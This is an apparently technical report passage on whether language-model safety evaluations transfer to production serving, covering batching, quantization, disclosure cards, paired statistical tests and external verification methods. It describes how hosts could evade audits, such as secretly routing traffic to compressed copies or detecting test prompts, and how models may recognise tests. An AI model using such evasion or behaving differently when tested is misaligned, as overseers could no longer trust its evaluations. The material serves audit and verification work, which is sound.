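Configuration details can help an attacker break into a server. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han et al., 2025) found 320,102 services for running or using language models that were reachable from the public internet in April 2025. Of the sampled servers running ComfyUI, a tool for building image and text pipelines, about 4.5% exposed their operating system, memory, GPU type and software version to any visitor, and about 1% exposed their queue of waiting jobs. An attacker can use the version number to look up known bugs, and the queue to time an attack for when the server is idle or busy.

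A monthly card is much less useful to an attacker than a live feed. It doesn't show the queue at a given moment, and the deployer can withhold the exact engine version from the public until after upgrading, while giving it to auditors immediately. Many of the servers that Hou and colleagues examined were open to anyone without a login, and hiding the version number wouldn't have fixed that.

Hou and colleagues cite research in which an attacker reconstructed other users' prompts by watching how a shared cache behaved. Disclosing on a card that prefix caching is on gives such an attacker a hint, though they could probably find out by timing a few requests. Deployers can address the underlying risk by keeping each customer's cache separate, and then say so on the card.

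Publishing a list of the prompts that flip would be more dangerous than disclosing any of these settings, because it would show people which harmful requests sometimes get through. Kadadekar recommends releasing summaries and information about the affected cases, without the harmful prompts or the answers.

### Figures that go out of date

Some entries will be wrong within weeks, and readers may not realise it. A dated change log would solve much of this. Abraham and Bucknall propose "component triggers", under which a provider must log any change to certain parts of a deployed system within a fixed time, even if nobody has shown that the change affects behaviour. Their list includes system prompts, safety classifiers, routing policies and the computing budget for each answer. For serving, it should also include the engine version, number formats, kernel mode and batching limits.

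A deployer could update the distributions monthly and add a log entry between updates only if the share in any range moves by more than, say, 10 percentage points. Logging every change would make the important entries harder to find.

The log becomes more useful if the deployer says in advance which changes invalidate a test result, as *Audit Cards* suggests with its obsolescence criteria. For example, a new format for the weights or cache could invalidate the published refusal rate until the deployer repeats the test. A new engine version might require only a spot check, and switching between batch sizes the test had already covered would require no retesting. An entry might read "14 November: production cache changed from BF16 to E4M3; safety tests not yet repeated."

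### Readers who overrate a small effect

Someone who reads that 90% of a service's output came from untested batch sizes may conclude that the safety results are worthless. The best way to prevent this is to print the measured effect in the same row, as the sample sheet does. Deployers should measure the effect themselves, because models differ too much for one deployer to use another's figure. Kadadekar also advises reporting flips in each direction separately from the average. In the sample sheet, the average alone would hide the one answer that became less safe.

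Longer documents don't necessarily inform people better. Chae and colleagues discuss the objection that compulsory disclosures can crowd out more useful information, and reply that their readers are technically capable and that a form should stay selective. The bank's staff may know little about GPUs, so selectivity matters more here. The sheet should start with the settings likely to have the largest effects, which would place precision and the system prompt well above batching.

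A detailed sheet could also make a service look safer than it is. Chae and colleagues call disclosures "safetywashing" when they create an appearance of safety without improving it. A deployer could fill in every setting correctly but write "not measured" all the way down the last column. Giving the number of those entries at the top of the sheet would make this easy to spot.

### What belongs on a public card

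Information should be public if it helps a customer judge the safety results and would reveal little to a competitor or an attacker. Details that are useful only for reproducing an answer can stay in the auditor's file.

| Information | Public card | Auditor's file |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name and date | Hash of every file in use |
| Engine | Name, with the exact version after a delay | Exact version, libraries and start-up options |
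| Hardware | Class of processor | Number per copy, and how they divide the work |
| Precision | Exact formats of weights and cache, and the quantization method | Everything needed to rebuild the compressed copy |
| Kernel mode, sampling defaults and length limits | In full | In full |
| System prompt | Version and date, with the text where possible | Full text |
| Batch sizes | Share of output in three or four ranges | Exact distribution by hour, and batching limits |
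| Cache and routing | Share of prompt tokens from cache; share of traffic on configurations that the tests covered | Figures for each group of servers |
| Batch membership | Nothing | Steps that include the auditor's prompts, with other users' identities removed |
| Differences from the safety tests | Every known difference, with flips in each direction or "not measured" | Prompts, answers and labels |
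| Changes | Dated log | The same log with exact versions and times |

A deployer could start by adding three lines to its existing system card: the number formats of the weights and cache, the sampling defaults, and whether the safety tests used the same formats and defaults. These settings change rarely and have larger measured effects than batching, and Together already publishes number formats for the models it hosts. The deployer could add ranges of batch sizes after measuring how much they matter for its own model.

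## How could an auditor test whether safety results hold in production?

An auditor can repeat a safety test under the production settings and compare the answers prompt by prompt. The auditor needs the deployer's configuration, a server that reproduces it, and a few thousand prompts. Kadadekar calls this approach exact-stack validation and recommends testing quantization first, then batching, and then the content of the batch. To turn the results into an estimate for the live service, the auditor also needs a record of how busy the servers are.

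### Setting up the comparison

The auditor starts with the differences between the test server and the production servers. In the hypothetical deployment with the sample sheet, the auditor would first test the 8-bit KV cache, the temperature of 1.0 and the long-context servers, because the deployer had not measured their effects.

Testing every combination of settings would be wasteful, since three batch sizes, two cache formats, two temperatures and two groups of servers already make 24 conditions. It takes fewer runs to test the complete production configuration at each batch size and compare the results with the original test. The auditor needs to find out which setting is responsible only if the results differ too much, and can do that by changing one setting at a time.

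An auditor who compares only two configurations that differ in several settings can't tell which setting caused a difference in results. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Moonshot's model Kimi K3 on the developer's own service, with reasoning on and a filter active, and at a third-party host, with reasoning off and no filter. The comparison helps a customer choose between the two services, but any difference in refusals could come from the host, the reasoning setting or the filter.

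The auditor also has to check that the replica works properly. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI-testing bodies, warns that compression, engine bugs and faulty chat templates can degrade a model in ways that are hard to detect from average scores. It advises evaluators to compare a small trial run with published results and investigate any large discrepancy.

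Finally, the batches have to form as intended. Banterhearts could confirm this for only 22.1% of the answers it checked in Study C. An auditor who controls the server can keep 31 filler requests running until the test answer is complete, then confirm the batch size in the engine's step log.

### Batch sizes as users experience them

Suppose half of a server's engine steps process one request and the other half process 31. The average step has 16 requests, but if each request gets one token per step, 31 of every 32 tokens, or about 97%, come from batches of 31. The average batch size weighted by tokens is therefore (1 × 1 + 31 × 31) ÷ 32, or about 30.

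A monitoring program that takes readings at regular intervals will produce a third figure, because it is more likely to take a reading during a slow step than a fast one. If the large steps take 20 milliseconds and the small ones take 10, two-thirds of the readings will show 31 requests, and the average reading will be 21.

Only some of the records that servers keep are detailed enough for the auditor to weight batch sizes by tokens.

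| Record | Can the auditor find the share of output at each batch size? |
|---|---|
| Triton's counts of requests and batches | No, they give only the average of 16 |
| Gauges in vLLM and TGI | Roughly, by weighting each reading by the number of requests it shows (98% instead of 97% in this example) |
| vLLM's histogram of tokens per step | Roughly, but it mixes prompt tokens with output tokens |
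| vLLM's iteration log | Yes, by weighting each step by its number of decoding requests |
| Dynamo's step records, full mode | Yes, in the same way |
| Dynamo's step records, sampled mode | Yes, approximately, after also correcting for the length of each step |

According to NVIDIA, Dynamo's sampled mode saves the latest record at each interval, so it tends to over-represent slow steps, much as a gauge does. The last correction is to weight each record by the number of decoding requests divided by the step's duration, which the record includes. NVIDIA's example record, with three requests in decode and a duration of 0.025 seconds, has a weight of 120 tokens per second.

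These weights apply when each decoding request produces one token per step. With speculative decoding, a request can produce several, so the auditor would need the actual token counts.

The auditor can then choose a few batch sizes that represent most of the output, such as 1, 8 and 32 for the invented deployment. If production sizes vary more widely, testing one size from each range in which the kernels work the same way should be enough. Banterhearts found that flips were about equally common at sizes 2 and 32, so testing many sizes probably adds little.

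### Running the same prompts

The auditor runs the same prompts under each condition. These should include harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and ordinary questions with known answers, which serve as capability controls. If refusals of harmful requests fall while scores on ordinary questions stay the same, the production settings affect safety in particular. If both fall, the server may have a general fault. The harmless requests would reveal whether a model looks safer only because it refuses more of everything.

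The auditor should also run the original condition twice, because some labels change even when the settings stay the same. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) measured this on about 25,000 benchmark questions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Repeating the same run switched 1.3% of answers between right and wrong. Changing to another engine, a single GPU or an older type of GPU switched 2.4% to 2.8%. None of these changes made the model significantly worse. These figures are for benchmark questions rather than refusals, but the same control applies. For example, if a plain rerun flips 1.0% of refusal labels and the production settings flip 1.2%, the settings explain little of the change.

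At the production temperature of 1.0, one answer per prompt is not enough, so the auditor could collect ten per prompt in each condition and compare the refusal rates for each prompt. NIST, the US standards agency, describes statistical models suited to such data in its report AI 800-3. These models can separate the difficulty of individual questions from other sources of variation, and NIST applied them to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks.

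The auditor should set the prompts, the scoring rules and the largest acceptable difference before seeing any results. NAAIMES calls this preregistration and considers it best practice. Without it, an auditor with a dozen possible comparisons could easily report the one that happened to look best or worst.

### Reading the answers that changed

The flips an automatic scorer finds are only candidates, and Kadadekar's review kept 17 of 63. Two reviewers should read each pair of answers without knowing which came from the production settings. They should also judge how much the unsafe answer would help someone cause harm, because a vague reply to a question about locks is less serious than working instructions for a weapon.

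An auditor can also look for flips that the scorer missed by reviewing only the pairs of answers whose text differs, because identical answers can't contain a flip. If the production settings change the text of 12% of 10,000 answers, roughly the share in Banterhearts' first seven models, the auditor has only 1,200 pairs to review. A language model can read most of them if people check a representative sample of its judgements, as NAAIMES advises.

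Random spot checks would be a poor substitute. If an auditor read 300 pairs and found no missed flips, the true share of missed flips could still be as high as 1%, several times the rate the auditor is trying to measure.

### Is the difference more than chance?

Suppose the auditor uses 10,000 harmful prompts, chosen to be harder than the deployer's original 1,000. The model gives 200 unsafe answers (2.00%) at batch size 1 and 220 (2.20%) at batch size 32. If these rates came from separate groups of prompts, the standard error of the difference would be 0.20 percentage points, as large as the difference itself, so the auditor could not tell whether batch size had affected the rate.

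But the prompts are the same, and almost all of them got the same label both times. Suppose 60 flipped, 40 toward an unsafe answer and 20 toward a safe one. McNemar's test uses only those 60. If batch size had no systematic effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of 40 or more going toward unsafe would be about 0.7%. The auditor can be fairly confident that this model is slightly less safe at batch size 32, at least on prompts like these, but should still report both counts.

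Kübler and colleagues recommend this exact, one-sided version of the test for checking whether a change in serving has made a model worse. Their results also show why a rule that raises an alarm at a fixed number of flips can mislead. An 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B changed 8.7% of scores without any loss of accuracy. An 8-bit KV cache changed 9.0%, but more of those changes were for the worse, and accuracy fell by 0.79 points (p = 0.00002).

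A single test over all prompts can miss a problem in one category. If a cache format weakened refusals only in Korean, thousands of unaffected English prompts would dilute the effect. Kübler and colleagues propose a second test of the worst-affected category, which allows for the fact that some category would look worst by chance even if none were affected.

### How many prompts are enough?

If a fraction f of prompts flip, the chance of seeing at least one flip among n prompts is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. At the 0.16% estimated for batching, the auditor needs about 1,900 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing one. With 1,000 prompts, the auditor has a 20% chance of seeing none. If 3,000 prompts produce no flips, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

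Other questions need more prompts, especially questions about direction.

| What the auditor wants to establish | Prompts needed | Assumed flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| That flips occur at all (95% chance of seeing one) | About 1,900 | 0.16% |
| That the flip rate is below 0.1% | About 3,000 | No flips seen |
| That the net change is within 0.5 points | About 2,100 | 0.6% |
| That the net change is within 0.2 points | About 13,000 | 0.6% |
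| That flips favour one direction by two to one | About 44,000 | 0.16% |

The third and fourth rows describe equivalence tests. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, because the test may have been too small. In an equivalence test, the auditor first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable change. The result passes only if the whole confidence interval lies inside the margin. For an 80% chance of passing when there is truly no net change, the auditor needs roughly 8.6 × flip rate ÷ margin² prompts.

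The margin has to be small relative to the model's rate of unsafe answers. Banterhearts Research Lab used 3 percentage points. If a model gives unsafe answers to 2% of harmful prompts, that margin would let the rate more than double. A margin of 0.5 points would be more sensible, and a tighter one might be right for requests about weapons.

Standard equivalence software can also fail when results are identical. In Banterhearts' capability tests, two of the three models scored exactly the same alone and in batches. The estimated variance was therefore zero, which broke the calculation, and the program reported that it had not established equivalence. An auditor can avoid this problem by counting the questions whose label changed. If none of 485 did, the flip rate is below about 0.6% with 95% confidence, well inside a 3-point margin.

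An auditor can save money by focusing on prompts that are likely to flip. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions at a temperature of 0.3. The score never changed on 5,604 of them. Dropping those questions cut the benchmark nearly in half and kept 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights and 89% of those caused by an 8-bit cache. A trimmed set is good for detecting a change, but it exaggerates how often ordinary prompts flip. To estimate the production rate, the auditor still needs a set of prompts chosen without regard to flipping.

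### Estimating the production rate

The transfer gap is the difference between the unsafe rate expected in production and the rate in the original test. For batch size,

transfer gap = the sum, over all batch sizes b, of [p(b) − e(b)] × r(b),

where p(b) is the share of production output tokens generated at size b, e(b) is the share in the test, and r(b) is the unsafe rate measured at that size. The invented deployment ran its whole safety test at size 1. With the auditor's harder prompts, and an unsafe rate of 2.10% at size 8, the calculation is:

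| Batch size | Production share p | Test share e | Unsafe rate r | (p − e) × r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 2.00% | −1.80 points |
| 8 | 30% | 0% | 2.10% | +0.63 points |
| 32 | 60% | 0% | 2.20% | +1.32 points |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | +0.15 points |

The expected production rate is 2.15%, against 2.00% in the test. In 100,000 harmful requests, that would mean about 150 more unsafe answers.

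If 50 prompts flipped at batch size 8, 30 of them toward unsafe answers, the 95% interval for the estimated gap would run from about 0.02 to 0.28 points. If the scorer makes the same mistake on both answers to a prompt, the error cancels out of the gap but still affects the 2.15% figure.

The same formula works for other settings if b stands for a configuration instead of a batch size. In the invented deployment, 8% of traffic goes to long-context servers that nobody has tested. If those servers gave unsafe answers 5% of the time, the production rate would rise from 2.15% to 2.38%. That increase would be larger than the batching gap, so the auditor should test those servers before refining the estimate for batch size.

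The result is approximate, mainly because r(b) is based on whole answers generated at one batch size. In production, an answer may start in a batch of eight and finish in a batch of 32, and such answers could be unsafe at a rate that differs from both measured rates. Models usually refuse in their first few words, so the batch sizes at the start of an answer probably matter most. But p(b) gives every token equal weight, and a long compliant answer has far more tokens than a short refusal. With a membership log, the auditor could calculate p(b) from only the first 50 tokens of each answer.

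The shares also describe all traffic, not harmful requests alone. If people send harmful requests mostly at night, when batches are small, weighting the results by these shares would count small batches too little.

### Replaying recorded traffic

Replaying a real day's load would remove much of the approximation. The deployer records when each request arrives, how long its prompt and answer are, and how much of the prompt comes from the cache. The auditor then sends a replica meaningless text of the same lengths at the same intervals, replacing some requests with test prompts. Each test prompt passes through a realistic sequence of batches as other requests come and go. The auditor can then estimate the production unsafe rate directly from the replay, without p(b) or r(b).

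Meaningless text can usually stand in for real requests, except on servers that derive one 8-bit scale from the whole batch. It is probably also a less accurate substitute for models built from specialist sub-networks, because the text determines which sub-networks process each token. Filler requests also need to share opening text wherever the real requests did, or the cache will behave differently.

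A replay is practical. If test prompts replace one request in ten on a server that handles 115,000 requests a day, the auditor can run 10,000 of them in less than a day. The auditor could then compare the replica's step records with those from production to check whether the batches matched.

A replica leaves out the components between the user and the engine, including the router. The fault that sent some Claude requests to the wrong servers in August 2025 would not have appeared in a replay on a single correctly configured server. The auditor should also send some of the prompts through the public service, while the deployer records which servers and batches handled them.

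### Deciding what the result means

The auditor compares the interval with a margin fixed in advance. If the whole interval is inside the margin, the published safety result holds well enough for these settings. If it is entirely outside, the deployer should publish the production rate or change the settings. If it crosses the margin, the auditor needs more prompts.

The invented deployment passes the batch-size test at a margin of 0.5 points because its interval ends at 0.28. The effect is probably real, but too small to change a customer's decision. The deployer could still eliminate it with batch-invariant kernels if it could accept the loss of speed.

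The auditor should report the most serious failures individually, however small the average difference between test and production results. For example, the report should include any case where the model refused to explain how to make a nerve agent in the test but explained it under production settings.

### When is a new test due?

The behavioural triggers that Abraham and Bucknall propose are of three kinds.

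| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold, for example in their wording or format | Update the documentation |
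| Component | A change to a part of the deployed system, such as the system prompt or routing policy | Log the change within a fixed time |

Someone must run a test to learn whether the capability trigger has been met, so the triggers work better in sequence. A logged component change, such as a new cache format, could trigger a quick test on a few hundred flip-prone prompts. If the answers drift more than usual, the auditor would run the full paired comparison. If refusals then change by more than the margin, the deployer would repeat the entire safety evaluation.

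Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations. Kübler and colleagues' reruns suggest that each deployer would have to measure its own background rate of changed scores before setting a threshold. In those reruns, moving the model to a different type of GPU would have set off an alarm at a threshold of 2% changed scores, even though quality did not drop.

A change in traffic doesn't always require new runs. If the hypothetical deployment grows and now produces 10% of its output in batches of eight and 90% in batches of 32, the auditor can put the new shares into the formula and get a gap of 0.19 points. If a third of the output moves to batches of 128, which nobody has tested, the auditor needs a new run at that size.

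A provider that knows the prompts in a fixed test set could also tune its system to answer them consistently while its other behaviour drifts. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the prompts or giving qualified outsiders a private set, but acknowledge that neither would eliminate the problem.

### What evaluators do today

Government evaluators already match some production settings. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, runs open-weight models on its own servers. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI chose the 8-bit version of this Chinese model because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its users. CAISI also used Z.ai's recommended sampling settings, context length and system prompt. It then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to rule out configuration errors and check that the 8-bit format had not significantly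 reduced performance.

That check is sensible, but both benchmarks measure capability. Kadadekar found compressed copies that kept their quality but stopped refusing many requests, so a matching science score is weak evidence that refusals match too. CAISI couldn't have made the same comparison for refusals, because Z.ai had published no safeguard results. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's own service or another host might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

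Small details of set-up can change scores considerably. CAISI used a custom prompt from Z.ai for mathematics problems, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) similarly used the developer's settings and reproduced one benchmark score. CAISI doesn't mention batch sizes in either description of the servers.

Evaluators sometimes deliberately test models in a different configuration from the one used in production. CAISI tested the capabilities of closed American models with the developers' system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. For most of these models, it tested the safeguards in the configuration available to the public.

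An auditor's access to a model can limit which tests they can run. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) before the model's planned open-weight release. Because of how the model was hosted, the institutes ran only some of their cyber tests, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based on one benchmark of 41 tasks.

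Evaluators who test before launch, as METR did with Claude Mythos 5.2, have no production traffic to match yet. They often have little time, too. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They add that evaluators who can use only the commercial service may hit rate limits before they have enough answers for a statistically significant result. A pre-release audit could test a range of likely batch sizes and wait for the first month of real traffic to set the weights p(b).

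Official guidance is beginning to cover serving. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) requested comments on a draft, NIST AI 800-2, which NAAIMES builds on. NAAIMES advises evaluators to record the provider and any known serving details, and notes that batching can change answers even at a temperature of zero. It also recommends calculating the number of test items needed in advance. An auditor has to adapt this advice because NAAIMES mainly covers capability tests and explicitly excludes refusal testing. For agents, it refers readers to other work, including an example protocol from METR.

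### What server records cannot settle

Even with perfect records of batch sizes, an auditor can't tell from engine logs whether the test prompts resemble what people really send. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 1% of blunt harmful requests and 6% of jailbreaks. A test with 80% blunt requests and 20% jailbreaks gives an unsafe rate of 2.0%. If half of real harmful requests are jailbreaks, the production rate is 3.5%. That gap of 1.5 points is ten times the one from batching in the invented deployment. A deployer could estimate the mix by classifying a sample of real requests, but a person or program would have to read users' messages.

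Real users also ask follow-up questions, rephrase requests that the model has refused, and build up to a harmful request over several messages. A test set of single messages can't measure how often these approaches work, whatever the batch size.

The model may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. NAAIMES warns that results may then not apply in real use, and that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its answer. Realistic traffic on the server doesn't help, because the other requests in a batch aren't part of the model's input. Only more realistic prompts can reduce this problem, and the auditor will find it hard to tell when they are realistic enough.

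## How could an outsider check that the disclosure is true?

An audit of a live service relies on the deployer's configuration sheet and batch logs, and either could be wrong. The bank can check a few entries on the sheet by sending prompts through the public API, but checking the others requires the model's weights, server records or access to the machines. No single method can confirm a distribution of batch sizes.

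### Comparing answers from two endpoints

A host that runs an open model unchanged should give the same range of answers as a trusted copy of that model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this idea into a statistical test. In their main experiment, they used 25 prompts at a temperature of 1 and collected about ten answers per prompt from each source. They measured the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token. The test then calculates

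distance = average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

If both sources run the same model, the distance should be close to zero. The tester can estimate how large a distance chance alone could produce by shuffling the answers between the two sets many times and recalculating the distance each time.

At a false alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for alterations such as 4-bit or 8-bit weights. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints serving Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than $1, but some providers' terms of service discourage such tests.

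Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model, so they can compare the service only with its own earlier answers. This comparison may reveal a change, but it can't show that the original description was true.

A dishonest host can also evade the test. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied a host that secretly sends some requests to a cheaper copy of the model. When 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit copy, the test flagged the host about 5% of the time, no more often than it flagged an honest one. Programs trained to recognise a model's style also could not tell 8-bit copies from the originals, and an 8-bit copy of Llama-3-70B scored almost the same as the original on a broad knowledge test (77.8% against 78.2%). A host could also recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the original model.

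Audits are better at detecting a completely different model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit that flagged 78% of trials in which another model had replaced the claimed one, and 8% of trials in which only the temperature had changed slightly. But it also flagged 61% of trials with a large change in reasoning effort, so a flag doesn't prove that the model was replaced.

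Identifying the hardware from outside is harder. Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, identified the GPU type with 83.9% to 100% accuracy when they had full access to the model. Their accuracy was at most three times that of random guessing when they had only the model's ordinary answers.

### Tracking token probabilities over time

Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely candidates along with each token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used these to monitor APIs for changes. They sent the single letter "x" every hour, asked for one token in reply, and compared the average log probabilities from two periods. Averaging is necessary because other requests in the batch shift the log probabilities slightly each time.

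They tried the method on 290 altered copies of five models, some with only tiny changes. It scored an altered copy as more different than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for Gao and colleagues' test. A year of hourly sampling at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 instead of $146.

Chauvin and colleagues followed 189 real endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. They asked several hosts about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius wouldn't give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Without confirmation from the hosts, nobody can say how many of the 37 were false alarms.

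This kind of tracking is a good check on a deployer's change log. If the log has no entry for 14 November but the probabilities jump that day and stay at the new level, the deployer needs to explain the jump. An outsider can't tell from the jump whether the cause was a new cache format, a new GPU or a new model.

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned token probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a later method that needs only the answers. They look for prompts on which two tokens are almost equally likely, because a small change in the model then visibly changes how often each one appears. They say this method costs a thirtieth as much as existing ones.

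### Rerunning logged requests

A verifier who has the weights can check an individual answer by running the prompt and the finished answer through the model in a single prefill pass, then comparing the results at each position with what the server reported. This is several times faster than generating the answer again, and it prevents one changed token from altering the text that follows.

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the server takes the 128 largest numbers from the model's final layer every 32 tokens and saves them as a compressed 258-byte fingerprint. The verifier recalculates these numbers and counts how many differ substantially in size. Honest servers with different GPUs and attention kernels differed on at most 28 of the 128. A hidden addition to the prompt changed at least 67, and a different model changed at least 125. With the limit set at 38 differences,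 TOPLOC classified every sample in these tests correctly.

However, the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation was small, and Ong and colleagues did not test compressed KV caches. Their method also has a serious loophole, because a host could have a small model write the answer and then run the full model over the text once to produce a valid fingerprint. The fingerprint shows that the full model processed the text, but not that it generated it.

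*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) closes this loophole by having the server and the verifier use the same random seed. With the seed fixed, sampling is almost deterministic, and more than 98% of tokens match. When a token differs, the verifier measures how far it fell behind the token the verifier would have picked. Averaged over 300 tokens, this score almost perfectly separated 4-bit weights from the original. Detecting an 8-bit KV cache took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

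The verifier needs the provider's seeds and sampling code to check outputs generated at temperatures above zero. At a temperature of zero no seed is needed, so anyone can check an open model today, but a dishonest host could run the disclosed model only for those requests.

### How batching sets the tolerance

A verifier has to allow for the differences an honest server produces. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found in *MarginGate* that batching changed 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens across five models at a temperature of zero. In a sample of 5,000 tokens, an honest server and the verifier could disagree on 15 to 65, so an operator who deliberately altered ten tokens might go unnoticed.

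Karvonen and colleagues set their tolerance by measuring honest servers with different GPUs and ways of dividing the work. The tolerance widens as the verifier accepts more set-ups. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a verifier that accepted two types of GPU could not use the standard score to detect reliably that a provider was running at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. It could do so when it used the same hardware and engine as the provider. A precise disclosure therefore makes cheating easier to catch, because the verifier can copy the set-up and use a narrower tolerance.

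Some differences between honest set-ups are large. For example, running the same model in Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM produced deviations about as large as those from an 8-bit KV cache. Someone has to decide whether to treat such a difference as noise or as a different configuration.

Batch-invariant kernels would remove the need for a batching tolerance. If the server and the verifier used the same hardware, software and seed, their results should match bit for bit, and any mismatch would mean something in the disclosure was wrong. The kernels might contain a mistake, so *Vosti* (2026) presents a tool that analyses kernel code to check, under stated assumptions, that batch size and cache hits can't alter the output.

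Exact matching is also possible with ordinary kernels if the operator records the batch size at every step. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* describes a program that reproduced a GPU's rounding exactly on ordinary processors, including one complete pass through a 4-billion-parameter model. Checking 3,200 requests a day on a much larger model would take about 30 server processors, allowing for a tenfold overhead. If an operator falsified 0.1% of its records, a random sample of 3,200 would include at least one false record 96% of the time.

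### Can replay confirm batch sizes?

An outsider can hardly check disclosed batch sizes by testing the API. Customers see only their own answers, and batching affects those answers in much the same way as a different GPU would. Even a customer who could work out the batch size for one request would know little about the batch sizes used for all customers over a month.

Replay is more promising, because an answer generated in a batch of 32 should match exactly only if the verifier reruns it at that size, or at another size that gives the same rounding. But *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* also reports that when the verifier used a different type of GPU, a wrong batch size changed the results only 1.03 to 1.08 times as much as the change of hardware did, which was too little to detect, while confusing two 4-bit formats changed them 21 to 27 times as much.

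The fast prefill check also failed to reveal the batch size used in decoding, even on the same type of GPU. A verifier would have to repeat the decode steps one by one, on matching hardware or in an exact simulation. Neighbouring batch sizes sometimes give identical results, so the verifier could at best confirm a range, which would be enough to check a public card that gives batch sizes in ranges.

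With batch-invariant kernels, batch size doesn't affect the answers, so an outsider could not use replay to detect that an operator had published false batch sizes. This matters less for safety, because batch size then can't affect refusals either.

Replay also checks only the steps in the log. If an operator left a group of servers out of the log, every sampled record could match and the published distribution would still be wrong. An auditor could look for missing servers by comparing the log's token totals with billing records, or with a count of the data entering and leaving the building.

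### Signed logs

A digital signature proves who produced a log and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are true. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) dismisses signed receipts as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect".

Signatures are still useful when combined with random checks. If the operator publishes a hash of each hour's log as soon as the hour ends, it can't rewrite a record after learning that the auditor has chosen it. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for training a model with the help of strangers' computers. Contributors submitted TOPLOC fingerprints without knowing which outputs would be checked, and lost rewards if a check failed.

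Random checks can also detect the mixed routing that the API test missed. If 20% of requests go to a compressed copy and the verifier can judge each logged request reliably, checking 20 requests at random gives a 99% chance of detecting that copy.

### Hardware attestation

Attestation relies on the processor's manufacturer instead of the operator. The server runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A customer can compare this measurement with the one expected for a published version of the software. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that a separate report can confirm that the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA Hopper model running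 in its protected mode.

Protection slows the model only modestly. When Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100 with 64 simultaneous requests, protection reduced throughput by about 3% and increased the time to the first token by 16%. The simulator in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* matched an H100 equally well with and without protection, so protected mode doesn't seem to affect rounding. An auditor could therefore combine attestation with exact replay.

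Attestation covers a setting only if the measurement includes it. If the measured software loads its weights or start-up options from an unmeasured file, the operator can change them without changing the signature. The expected measurement must come from software that outsiders can inspect, which is easier for vLLM than for a company's private engine. The method also depends on particular hardware. *FlashProve-Next* notes that it does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, so it could not cover all of a service such as Claude, which runs partly on TPUs.

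Physical access is a further weakness. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that designers built these environments to resist attacks by other software. A deployer that owns the machines can physically open them. Renting protected servers from a cloud company reduces this risk, since the deployer would need the company's help to do so.

Attestation could provide the best evidence on batch sizes. A deployer could publish a version of its engine that writes one record per step and signs each record with a key that only the attested software can use. The deployer could then not invent records. It could still run other servers without this software, or send dummy requests to make the batches look larger, so the auditor would also need to know how many servers handle public traffic.

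### When the verifier can't have the weights

For closed models, only the developer or an auditor it trusts with the weights can rerun requests. Cryptographic proofs could in theory let anyone check an answer without seeing the weights, but they are still far too slow. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that running and proving one inference with Llama-2-70B took 13.9 hours, although checking the proof took only 46 seconds.

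These proofs usually describe a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. A real server running in BF16 can pick a different token when two tokens score almost equally, and *FlashProve-Next* warns that an honest provider then can't produce a valid proof. *IMMACULATE* (2026) avoids this by having the provider prove how far the server's scores deviated from those of the full-precision model, so ordinary rounding needn't count as cheating. This again requires a tolerance, and a provider could still cheat within it.

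### Inspection on site

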